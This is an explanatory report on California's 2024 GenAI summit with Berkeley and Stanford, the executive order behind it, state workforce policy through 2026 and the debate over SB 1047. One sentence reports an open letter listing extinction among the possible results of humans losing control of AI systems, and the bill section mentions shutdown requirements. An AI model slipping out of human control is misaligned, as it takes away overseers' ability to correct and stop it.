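# California's 2024 Joint Summit on Generative AI with UC Berkeley and Stanford

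## The executive order that called for the summit

The Joint California Summit on Generative AI was a one-day conference on 29 May 2024 at the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in San Francisco. Generative AI, which California's government shortens to GenAI, is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, audio or other content in response to a request. Two state bodies ran the event: the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz), which promotes business and investment, and the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which manages the state's own purchasing, technology and staff. Their partners were UC Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society (Berkeley CDSS) and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). More than 100 people attended, according to Stanford HAI's *Governor Newsom Convenes GenAI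 Leaders for Landmark Summit* (2024), including several lawmakers, according to Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom called for the summit almost nine months before it was held, when he signed *Executive Order N-12-23* on 6 September 2023. ChatGPT was then less than a year old. The order covers the summit in one sentence, and most of the rest concerns how state departments should study, buy and use GenAI.

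### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the governor to the officials who work under him. The California Attorney General, in *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992), called it "a formal written directive of the Governor" and traced the power to issue one to the state constitution, which charges the governor with faithfully executing the laws. The California State Assembly's *The Executive Branch*, a chapter of an official guide to state government, lists GovOps among the eleven large agencies whose heads form the governor's cabinet. Those agencies have to follow executive orders. Newsom acknowledged the limit of this power by addressing several of his instructions to agencies "subject to my authority".

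That authority does not extend to the Legislature. Under the attorney general's opinion, a governor cannot use an order to amend a statute or qualify how it operates. New policy and the spending for it normally have to go through the Legislature. *The Governor's Powers Under the Emergency Services Act*, published on SCOCAblog, a legal site that follows the state's supreme court, treats a declared emergency as the exception. Newsom could therefore tell GovOps to write purchasing rules, but he could involve lawmakers only by telling his agencies to "engage with the Legislature" as they wrote them. Courts and voters can also check a governor's power, as SCOCAblog's *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order* points out, and the Legislature can take back any power it gave the governor by statute.

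The 2023 order also sets no rules for what companies such as OpenAI or Google may build or how they must test it, and its closing paragraph states that it creates no rights a person could enforce in court. Similarly, *California Governor Aims to Soften AI's Impact on Workers*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says that a later Newsom order on AI and jobs, N-6-26, gave private employers no immediate legal obligations.

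An executive order can still affect companies indirectly, because the state is a large customer that sets terms for its contractors, and some of its agencies write regulations. Newsom has since relied more on regulation than he did in the milder 2023 order. In September 2026, he ordered agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, two years after he vetoed tougher rules from the Legislature, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

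### Section 6

In section 6 of the order, Newsom directs GO-Biz, in consultation with GovOps, to "pursue a formal partnership" with Berkeley CDSS and Stanford HAI. The partners are to evaluate the effects of GenAI on California and work out what the state should do "to advance its leadership in this industry". He also directs the same agencies, "beginning in the fall of 2023", to plan and host a summit with the two institutes in 2024. The summit's subject is the effect of GenAI on "California and its workforce", and how everyone concerned "can support growth in a manner that safeguards Californians".

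GovOps leads the GenAI programme across the administration, but Newsom gave the university partnership to GO-Biz, the state's economic development office. That choice fits the wording of Section 6, which is partly about protecting people from the technology and partly about keeping the industry in California. Both aims were in the order before anyone drew up the summit's programme.

The order directed Newsom's staff to "pursue" a partnership with the universities. He could not order either university to enter one, because Stanford is private and a board of regents governs the University of California. The California Governor's Office's summary of the order, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*, is less careful, using the phrase "establish a formal partnership". The office's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024), from the day of the summit,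 uses "pursue" again and announces no signed agreement. The office did not write of a "partnership created after" the order until September 2024, when Newsom asked the heads of the two institutes to help lead a working group on the most capable AI models.

Section 6 provides no budget for the summit. It does not require the agencies to publish a report or send the governor recommendations afterward, and it does not specify any decision for the participants to reach. Other sections of the order are much more demanding. Section 1 gives four agencies 60 days to draft a report on the benefits and risks of GenAI. Section 2 calls for a threat analysis by March 2024, then a classified briefing for the governor, then public recommendations where secrecy allows. Section 6 sets only a year for the summit, and a day of well-attended talks would meet its requirements.

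The universities hoped for somewhat more. In September 2023, Tiffany Lohwater, an assistant dean at Berkeley CDSS, told Berkeley's student newspaper, The Daily Californian, that the partnership was an opportunity to "contribute to analysis and recommendations". Stanford HAI (2023) announced a "symposium" on how the state could influence AI nationally and globally, and its co-director, Fei-Fei Li, called the invitation "a prestigious honor". Neither institute said that the event itself would have to produce a document or a decision.

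### Why Berkeley and Stanford

Newsom gave his reasons in the preamble's "whereas" clauses, which are not binding but explain the instructions that follow. He called Berkeley CDSS and Stanford HAI "world-leading research institutions in GenAI" and said that their location in California created "a unique opportunity for academic research and government collaboration".

A later clause concerns computing power. Building and studying large AI models takes many specialised chips, which big companies can afford but most universities cannot. Newsom wrote that research institutions face "significant barriers" in getting access to them, and that a joint public and private effort should overcome the problem. This is a reason to bring universities, the state and companies together, but a weaker reason to choose Berkeley and Stanford, since the clause covers research institutions in general. The order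 describes no contest or selection criteria, and California has other strong candidates, such as Caltech and UCLA.

The preamble also states that California is home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Newsom cited no source for the figure. Two months later, the California Government Operations Agency repeated it in its *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), with a link to a July 2023 Axios article. The governor's office used 35 again on the day of the summit, but gave the count as 32 in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) on 29 September 2024.

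The change probably means little. Three groups that had backed the AI safety bill Newsom vetoed that day also used the number 32, which they attributed to a list in Forbes magazine (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Such a count changes whenever editors revise their list, so the drop is not evidence that three companies left the state. In May 2026 the California Governor's Office (2026) put the figure at 33 of the top 50 "private" AI companies. A count of private companies leaves out Google and Nvidia, both Californian, so it is at best a rough measure of the state's weight in AI.

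### Who paid

The order included no budget, and private donors supplied the first money. The organisers thanked Kathy Kwan, Alan Eustace and the McGovern Foundation for "philanthropic seed funding" on the event's web page, Stanford HAI's *Joint California Summit on Generative AI* (2024). Eustace is a former Google executive, and the foundation supports uses of AI for public benefit. The money went to the two university institutes to make the summit possible.

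Five other organisations gave in-kind support: the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the Kapor Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the San Francisco Foundation, and the California Council on Science & Technology, which advises the state government. The organisers did not describe this support or give amounts. No AI developer appears among the donors. Two state agencies spent staff time on the event, so the public also bore some of the cost.

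### What the agencies had delivered by 29 May 2024

The executive order called for many tasks besides the summit, and those had firmer dates. The table lists the main ones and their status on the day of the summit.

| Task in the order | Deadline | Position on 29 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the benefits and risks of GenAI | 60 days after signing | Out since November 2023 |
| Guidelines for buying and using GenAI | January 2024 | Out since 21 March 2024 |
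| Secure environments for testing tools | March 2024 | Ready for the first trials |
| Analysis of threats to energy infrastructure | March 2024 | Work still under way that September |
| Guidelines on vulnerable communities | July 2024 | Not yet due |
| Training for state workers | July 2024 | Not yet due |
| Criteria for judging effects on state workers | 1 January 2025 | Not yet due |
| Summit with Berkeley and Stanford | 2024 | Took place that day |

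GovOps called the November 2023 report the first major product of the order. It surveys what state government might do with GenAI, such as translating forms, summarising public comments and converting programs from obsolete computer languages. It also covers risks, including false but fluent answers and models that amplify biases in their data. Some of its rules were for immediate use, including one that barred state employees from putting residents' data into free tools such as ChatGPT under any circumstances. The report offers little analysis of jobs, though it cites a Goldman Sachs warning that GenAI could affect 300 million jobs worldwide, and concludes that California must train and support its workers.

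The purchasing guidelines followed in March, about two months late. They require each agency to make an employee responsible for monitoring its GenAI tools and to assess the risks to people before using one, according to the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters (2024). The state's technology department reviews any GenAI contract before the agency signs it. According to the California Government Operations Agency's *California releases GenAI guidelines* (2024), the risk assessment for moderate- and high-risk uses began with a trial period. CalMatters also reported that Stanford HAI was among the outside contributors to the state's GenAI work, so one of the summit's hosts was already advising the state before the summit.

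CalMatters also found a large gap in the guidelines, which cover only generative AI. Some of the worst damage in California had come from older software. After the state's unemployment office began using a fraud-detection algorithm from Thomson Reuters, it denied more than 600,000 claims. The new rules would not have covered that algorithm. Amy Tong, who headed GovOps, replied that this did not make the rules weak. She and the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, compared the order's tasks to writing a book, with the 2023 report as the foreword, the purchasing rules as the table of contents, and guidance on marginalised communities and the workforce as the chapters. That guidance was still to come at the time of the summit, whose stated subject was the workforce.

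The third product was the most concrete. On 9 May 2024 the state signed agreements with Accenture, Deloitte, Ignyte Group, INRIX and SymSoft Solutions to test GenAI tools for six months. The terms are in the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). Each company would receive $1. The tools, which drew on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, addressed five problems:

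- traffic congestion on highways
- the safety of vulnerable road users
- answers to businesses' tax questions
- access to public benefits for people who are not fluent in English
- the paperwork of health-facility inspections

The tax department's trial was a modest first step. The department took more than 660,000 calls a year, and its staff had to search the tax code by hand while listening to the caller. Its director, Nick Maduros, wanted software that would follow the call and bring up the relevant passage, which the worker could use or ignore. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2024), that the software would work only on recordings during the trial, not live calls. An administration spokesperson told Nguyễn (2024), in *California to tap generative AI tools to increase services access*, that all the tools were low risk because none involved confidential or personal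 data. Companies also had to disclose which language models they used, a small example of the state's leverage as a buyer.

Maduros said the tool would assist workers, not replace them. That same month, Newsom presented a plan to close a $27.6 billion budget shortfall, partly by eliminating 10,000 vacant state posts, and in the same presentation he described GenAI as a way to streamline services, according to Government Technology's *The May Budget Revise Is Upon Us*. He did not propose filling the posts with software, but a state employee could reasonably have wondered how the two plans were related.

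Meredith Lee, the chief technical adviser at Berkeley CDSS, supported limited trials as a way to contain the risks, but she told the Associated Press that testing would have to continue beyond six months if the state used the tools more widely. The trials had begun twenty days before the summit, which her college helped open.

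## The programme, the speakers, and the discussion of work and public benefit

Stanford HAI scheduled the summit from nine to five and listed it under the topics "Workforce" and "Labor". About a hundred people attended in person, and Stanford HAI streamed the event live for others. According to the California Governor's Office, which also posted a link to a recording, panellists discussed how GenAI is changing work in California, how it might help with urgent problems such as climate change, and which gaps in infrastructure could hold those uses back.

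The organisers recorded little else about the panels. They published an agenda beforehand, but their accounts of the day give no panel titles and quote only Newsom, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley CDSS. Reporters concentrated on the same three people, who talked on stage for about an hour. Neither Courthouse News nor GovTech's *AI Summit* describes a panel. The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*, a web page of milestones under the 2023 order, lists a September 2024 showcase of language models but not the summit.

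### Who spoke

Stanford HAI's list of 31 speakers gives a better idea of the programme. Most of the names fall into short alphabetical runs, each headed by one person out of sequence. Newsom's name, for instance, comes before those of Chayes and Li, and Courthouse News confirms that he moderated their conversation. If the rest of the list works the same way, there were four panels, each listed with its moderator first.

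| Probable moderator | Names that follow | Probable subject |
|---|---|---|
| DJ Patil, Berkeley CDSS fellow and former US chief data scientist | Jason Elliott, governor's office; Maryana Iskander, Wikimedia; Ann Patterson, governor's office; Louis Stewart, Nvidia | Unclear |
| Stewart Knox, state labour secretary | Catherine Bracy, TechEquity Collaborative; Sonya Christian, California Community Colleges; Sara Flocks, California Labor Federation; Eraina Ortega, state human resources department; Fernando Pérez, Berkeley | Work |
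| Ben Chida, governor's office | Fred Blackwell, San Francisco Foundation; Anamitra Deb, Omidyar Network; Isabelle Hau, Stanford; Zachary Pardos, Berkeley; Allison Scott, Kapor Foundation | Education and public benefit |
| Amy Tong, head of GovOps | Liana Bailey-Crimmins, state technology department; Robin Carnahan, US General Services Administration; Daniel Ho, Stanford; Christopher Manning, Stanford; Matei Zaharia, Databricks and Berkeley | Government use and infrastructure |

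The subjects are guesses based on the speakers' jobs, and not everyone fits. Pérez, who co-founded Project Jupyter, a set of free programming tools, seems an odd choice for a panel on work. Of the remaining names, Bridget Agyare, a Berkeley graduate, and Allison Jia, a Stanford master's student, are near the top of the list. Dee Dee Myers, the director of GO-Biz, and the incoming heads of the two universities, Jonathan Levin of Stanford and Rich Lyons of Berkeley, are at the end and probably closed the day.

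Most of the 31 speakers were connected to the hosts. Nine worked for the governor or his agencies, and another 13 had ties to Berkeley or Stanford. The three foundation officers came from organisations that had given the event in-kind support, and Stewart sat on the board of a fourth supporter, the California Council on Science & Technology. The other five, Carnahan, Iskander, Christian, Bracy and Flocks, had no listed tie to a host or supporter. Carnahan was the only federal official, and Flocks was the only speaker from organised labour, although Bracy's nonprofit also campaigns on the tech industry's effects on workers.

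No legislators were on the list of speakers, although several attended and the Legislature was considering many AI bills at the time. The list also included no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, whose models the state had begun testing that month. The two companies with speakers were Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, and Databricks, which sells data and AI software. Leaving out the biggest developers kept the day from becoming an industry showcase, but it also meant that no speaker could answer for what those companies were building.

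### The questions about work

Li made the remarks on work that the press reported. According to GovTech, she counted shifts in the labour market among the real threats from AI and said that AI "has to augment people; it cannot replace people". Few people at the summit would have disagreed. It is harder to settle who decides whether a given tool augments workers or replaces them. The speakers from the state, the colleges and the unions had different concerns about that question, which they set out on other occasions.

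Training was the main concern for the state as an employer. In a GovTech story about the courses that California later gave its staff, Tong said that academics, unions, companies and community groups had all wanted the state to educate its workforce about GenAI. CSAC's *Back to the Future* (2025) reports that she still spoke of tools that would augment state workers when she addressed county officials the next year.

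Christian wanted the community colleges to have a say in how AI changed teaching. In a March 2024 lecture, two months before the summit, she said that "standing on the sidelines" was not an option. The California Community Colleges' *Generative AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2024) repeats the remark in its opening pages. The colleges' governing board had already made GenAI one of three strategic directions in September 2023, the month Newsom issued his order.

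Flocks gave the unions' case to a state Assembly hearing on 7 August 2024, ten weeks after the summit. Her testimony, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Labor and Employment* (2024), went back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the years after 1811. She said they objected to employers who used machines to get around apprenticeships, decent pay and control over working hours, and who refused to negotiate, but had nothing against technology itself. She thought AI made the same problem harder because workers can't take apart an algorithm as they can a loom. She also worried that large employers and venture capitalists were funding tools to watch staff and cut labour costs, including software that rates how likely employees are to join a union. She wanted policymakers to consider which tools companies choose to develop, and to invest in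 ones that would make a hotel housekeeper's job less backbreaking.

Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work programme at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, testified on the same panel. She was not on the summit's list, although she works at one of the host universities. She proposed giving workers the right to know which technologies their employer uses, to override them to prevent harm, and to bargain over them. She also argued that regulation should cover all data-driven software at work, from scheduling programs to productivity trackers. The summit, like the state's purchasing guidelines, covered only generative AI.

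Training addresses only part of this. A course on GenAI may help an office worker whose tasks are changing, but it does little for a warehouse worker whose pace and dismissal depend on a tracking system. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who chaired the hearing, said the Legislature had considered dozens of AI bills that year, yet "we haven't really heard much about" the technology's impact on workers. Her remark is striking because it came ten weeks after a summit on "California and its workforce", though she may not have had the summit in mind.

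### What the state has done about jobs since

The first results concerned the state's own employees. In July 2024 four state bodies issued *Building a GenAI-Ready State Workforce* (State of California, 2024), a 19-page guide that makes department leaders responsible for deciding how to use GenAI and commits the state to training its staff. A five-course certificate started the same month. Unions could comment on the training before its release, according to CalHR's *California Launches GenAI Training for State Employees* (2024), and the nonprofit InnovateUS helped develop it at no cost to the state. The 2023 order already required the training, so none of this depended on the summit.

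The California Government Operations Agency's *Supporting a GenAI ready State Workforce* later gave departments criteria for evaluating their GenAI projects. It is dated July 2025, six months after the order's deadline for criteria on state workers. The agency wanted human staff to keep overseeing decisions and departments to test the tools for bias, accuracy and security.

Private-sector jobs came later. On 21 May 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26, on the disruption that AI might bring to workers and small businesses. It consists largely of studies and recommendations, with these main deadlines, according to Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026):

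- **Within 90 days:** a report on early warning signs of job losses, and a public dashboard that uses unemployment insurance data to track AI's effects.
- **By 15 October 2026:** reviews of state training programmes and of how collective bargaining deals with new technology, plus an "AI playbook" for helping laid-off workers in exposed occupations.
- **Within 180 days:** recommendations on severance pay, on stock as compensation for displaced workers, and on a state programme that supports people whose employers cut their hours. The labour agency must also assess whether the law on layoff notices could serve as an early warning.
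- **Twice a year through 2027:** a summary of what businesses report about technology's part in their hiring decisions.

Newsom also asked agencies to look at employee-owned companies and "universal basic capital", the idea of giving everyone a stake in the wealth that AI produces. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Governor of California, 2026), the announcement of the order, describes the state's earlier steps on AI, starting with the 2023 order, but does not mention the summit.

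The dashboard appeared on 25 June, well before its deadline. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, combined unemployment insurance claims with measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Through May 2026 they found no statewide surge in AI-related layoffs, and the share of claims from exposed workers was not significantly higher than before the pandemic. However, claims by college graduates in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release in 2022 and stayed high. There were also increases in the San Francisco Bay Area and the technology industries. The researchers found no large disproportionate increases by race, ethnicity, gender or age, according to the Governor of California (2026).

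In September 2026, claims from highly exposed occupations rose modestly from the month before, but the three-month average fell from about 52,200 to 49,900 on a measure of potential exposure and from about 71,800 to 65,300 on a measure of observed exposure.

These numbers are reassuring about mass layoffs but less so about work in general. People generally need recent earnings from a job to qualify for unemployment insurance, so the tracker would miss a graduate who was never hired. It also links claims to occupations but not to the reasons for layoffs, so a worker in an exposed job may have lost it because of high interest rates or a failed product.

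Senate Bill 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, may help with the second problem. Companies that must give notice of a mass layoff will have to disclose when AI or other automation is the cause, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law relies on employers to give the reason honestly, and it doesn't change how large a layoff must be to require notice. On the same day, Newsom signed a ban on disciplining or firing someone on the basis of AI alone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Worker advocates had been seeking that kind of human review, among other protections, in 2024.

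Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the ban in 2025, calling it "overly broad" and "unfocused". His change of position probably had more to do with politics than with anything he heard at the Commonwealth Club. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), union leaders had told him that a package of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two, both of which would have protected health care workers.

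### The $25 million pledge

The day's most tangible news on public benefit was a pledge by three private donors, the Kapor Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the San Francisco Foundation, to give $25 million to organisations that put equity at the centre of AI development. All three had officers on the speakers' list, probably on the same panel. The governor's office did not mention the pledge in its release.

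The donors' aims were broad. In Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and San Francisco Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024), they called for investment in five areas:

- education that prepares students to use and build new technologies
- training and "worker power" for groups that the technology sector underrepresents
- products that address inequities
- advocacy for regulation and accountability
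- solutions to the Bay Area's housing crisis

Housing, a surprising item in a pledge about AI, was already part of the San Francisco Foundation's mission, so some of the $25 million might go to work the foundations were doing anyway. The donors did not say whether the money was new, how much each would give, over how many years, or how they would choose recipients. They described the sum as an "initial investment" that would "drive immediate action", but Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, said in the same release that his organisation was in "the early stages of exploring" what AI could do for equity.

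The pledge is also hard to track. Neither the joint release nor the San Francisco Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25 Million to Center Equity in AI* (2024) names any recipients. All three organisations routinely make grants, so they might have funded a later AI project even without the pledge. The donors presented the commitment as a response to Newsom's 2023 order and the summit as the place to announce it.

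In his May 2026 order, Newsom returned to the question of who should pay for publicly useful AI. He gave GovOps until 15 October to suggest ways to encourage AI projects that the market would not fund by itself. According to Akin Gump, the options he listed go well beyond philanthropy. They include reserving computing power for public-interest research, and voluntary or mandatory programmes that would direct part of AI companies' revenue to such projects.

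## What Newsom said and announced, and the argument over regulation

On stage, Newsom asked Li and Chayes, "How the hell do we stay on top of this?", according to GovTech. Both were enthusiastic about the technology and wanted more people to use it. They were also worried about it, though less about the catastrophes that a safety bill then before the Legislature was meant to prevent.

### The conversation

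Li dismissed talk of human extinction as "sci-fi". Besides the upheaval in the labour market, she took seriously the threats of disinformation, bias and loss of privacy, which she said many people in the audience were already working on.

Many specialists disagreed with her about extinction. Within days of the summit, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter that listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the safety bill with that letter.

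Newsom asked whether 2024 might bring the last free and fair election. Chayes answered that "it is possible", Courthouse News reported. Li agreed that the threat to democracy was real and said that public education was essential to countering it. She added that the country had done a poor job of educating people about social media.

Chayes was more hopeful about who might use AI. She compared unequal access to GenAI with the "deserts" where people lack a good internet connection, and said it could be "a great democratizer" if communities used it to solve their own problems. She also saw this as the way to make GenAI safer, arguing that many communities would test a system more thoroughly than a few large companies could, provided that a human always stayed "in the loop".

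She wanted open models for government, separate from those the private sector develops. Combined with the state's large stores of data, these models could improve social services and health care. She also said that AI in general should be open source, so that anyone could obtain and inspect it for free.

This proposal is in tension with her fear about elections. A county welfare office can use an open model, but so can someone who wants to fake a candidate's voice, and the developer can't take the model back. Chayes proposed to address many of the risks by releasing systems and testing "the heck out of" them in use. The safety bill would have required developers of the largest models to do much of their testing before release.

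Both researchers called for a "moonshot mentality", a joint effort by universities, government, nonprofits and industry on the scale of the Apollo programme. Li cited the internet, GPS and biotechnology as earlier advances that owed much to the public sector. When Newsom asked about her hopes and fears, she said her top concern was American leadership in AI. Chayes stressed large-scale education and said applications for Berkeley's computer science, data science and statistics degrees had risen nearly 50 percent for the coming year.

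### Newsom's message to lawmakers

Newsom agreed about leadership, though he was thinking mainly of California's. He did not want to "cede this space" to rivals in other states or countries. He warned that the state could end up in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "the shiny object" (White, 2024, *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*, Politico). The trade publication PYMNTS carried the same remarks.

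Newsom's deputy chief of staff, Jason Elliott, had made a similar case earlier in the day. He said California was in first place but would not stay there unless it defended its position, partly by working with companies headquartered in the state.

Newsom also gave a reason to regulate, saying that when the inventors of a technology ask the government for rules, "that's a different environment". He told the audience that he felt "a deep sense of responsibility to get this right" (Nguyễn, 2024, *California's push for measures targeting AI discrimination and deepfakes*, Associated Press).

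Newsom was less flattering about the Legislature. He said that about 20 AI bills were moving through it and that their authors understood the subject to varying degrees. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, published the following week by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that California had considered over 50 AI-related bills. The two figures are compatible if Newsom was leaving out bills that had already failed.

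His warning was general enough to apply to any of the bills. He deflected a question about the most contested one, Senate Bill 1047. The Senate had passed it 32–1 the week before, and he was being cautious because it had a good chance of reaching his desk.

### What he announced

Newsom announced very little. The California Governor's Office listed no new order, programme, spending or position on a bill in its release that day. The only new money was the $25 million pledged by private donors.

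According to Nguyễn, Newsom said that the state was considering at least three more AI tools, including one to tackle homelessness. These would have added to the trials that the state had begun earlier in May. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he gave no budget or start date and did not commit his agencies to using the tools.

On 5 September 2024, Newsom invited developers to propose GenAI tools for housing and homelessness, and for the analysis behind the state budget, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom seeks to harness the power of GenAI to address homelessness* (2024). This was the formal start, more than three months after the summit. He had previewed the homelessness project at the summit, but the idea probably began earlier, since he was already describing the tool that day.

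### Li's objection to sorting models by size

On stage, Li criticised one of the Legislature's bills. Courthouse News reported that she said it would regulate AI models by size, measured in computing power. She worried that this might hurt smaller developers and protect big technology companies. Courthouse News did not name the bill, but her description fits SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat.

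Most AI bills that year dealt with particular uses, such as hiring or political advertising, but Wiener's dealt with the models themselves. As it stood on 29 May, the bill would have required the developer of a "covered model" to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety plan, and certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying. The bill was meant to prevent extreme harms, such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

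Li's entire objection depends on which models the bill covered, and Wiener changed that a week after she spoke. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows the new wording beside the old.

On the day of the summit, the bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or if it used enough computing power that the developer could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. The bill set no minimum cost.

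From 5 June, a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing power, at average cloud prices. Wiener removed the clause about similar performance.

Some invented models show the difference. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. At that price:

| Training operations | Computing cost | Text on 29 May | Text from 5 June |
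|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $140 million | Covered | Covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^25 | $35 million | Covered only if its expected performance matched that of a 2024 model above 10^26 | Not covered |

The middle row depends heavily on the price. Mowshowitz also estimated $110 million for developers who rented older chips. At that price, the same model would cost $132 million and fall under both versions. The bill left it to the developer to make a reasonable assessment of the cost.

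Li's worry about small developers was therefore more justified on 29 May than a week later. Few startups could have spent $70 million on one training run in 2024, and the Assembly committee wrote in June that the bill targeted models "not yet known to exist". But computing gets cheaper, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it, so a small company might have built a model covered by the May text within a few years.

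The May text did let such a company claim an exemption if its model was no more capable than one already known to be safe, but the company had to certify this under penalty of perjury. That is an unpleasant requirement for a startup, even when its model clearly qualifies.

Wiener replied that he had never meant to target small companies. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, and he wanted the bill to be "light touch". The new cost threshold carried out that aim. He was still answering the same criticism in August, when Fortune (2024) reported him saying that the bill would apply only to companies spending more than $100 million to train a model or $10 million to fine-tune one, which means training an existing model further on new data.

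The change would exempt more powerful models each year, because $100 million buys a more powerful model as computing gets cheaper. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, complained that the law would now become weaker over time instead of stricter. He conceded that this might matter little in practice if the leading companies kept spending far more than $100 million.

Li's objection still applied indirectly after the amendments. Many small developers build on large models that companies such as Meta release openly. Critics feared that the bill would make those companies responsible for whatever others did with modified copies, and that the companies might stop releasing their models as a result.

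Wiener amended the bill in June to address part of this. A developer would no longer be responsible for a version that someone else had fine-tuned with more than a quarter of the original computing power, and the shutdown requirement would not apply to copies outside the developer's control. The California Legislature's final text replaced the one-quarter rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Below that threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over the risks from modified copies, so a company might well have decided it was simpler to keep its model closed.

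The claim that the bill would protect big technology companies is weaker. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Large companies sometimes benefit from rules their rivals can't afford to follow, but this bill would have exempted most of those rivals.

The bill would also have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, similar to what Li and Chayes had asked for on stage. In the final version, this work depended on funding from the Legislature.

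Li and Wiener were also partly talking about different dangers, so someone could agree with both. Li had called extinction science fiction, while Wiener told KQED that shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon was "not science fiction at all", because people were already trying to do such things.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August. The final version would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have placed a Board of Frontier Models inside GovOps.

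Newsom still seemed undecided in mid-September, when he spoke at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He had just watched two AI leaders argue about the bill backstage. He said the outcome of a bill like this can depend on "who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*.

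Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted it for ignoring how people use a system. A large model would face strict standards even for "the most basic functions", whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI was heading and that could keep up with it.

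Newsom and Li both disliked sorting models by size, but for nearly opposite reasons. Li feared that the bill would burden small developers, while Newsom complained that it left small models out. Covering those models to meet his objection would have increased the burden she feared. He shared her broader concern about innovation, saying the bill might curtail it, but there is little sign in his message that her argument at the summit persuaded him. He cited the risk analyses agencies were doing under the 2023 order and did not mention the summit.

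His objection about smaller models had some merit, since a small model trained on biological data could be dangerous and the bill would not have covered it. His objection about basic functions was weaker. A general-purpose model that can help someone build a weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window, whether or not a hospital or a bank has adopted it, which is a reason to test the model itself.

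The bill also made some allowance for changes in technology. From 2027, GovOps could have revised the number of operations that made a model subject to the rules. But it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so models that cost less would have stayed exempt unless the Legislature acted.

Newsom was open to regulation in principle. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act if Congress did not. He promised to work with the Legislature, and the same day asked Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to help lead the frontier policy working group. He also signed SB 896, which wrote parts of the 2023 order into law, including the analysis of GenAI threats to critical infrastructure.

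Senator Scott Wiener found Newsom's reasons for the veto contradictory because they faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said the companies' safety promises were voluntary and unenforceable. His office also listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among the bill's supporters.

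Wiener's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. Newsom could have given it at the summit, three months before the final votes, when he had an audience of experts and a critic of the bill beside him, but he chose to talk about over-regulation in general. Wiener introduced a different bill, SB 53, the next year, and Newsom signed it.

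### The election deepfake laws

At the summit, Newsom was more open to rules about elections. He described a conversation with someone who feared AI would undermine elections. He said he had "personal reasons to believe that's legit" and mentioned faked voices and videos, bots and persuasion campaigns.

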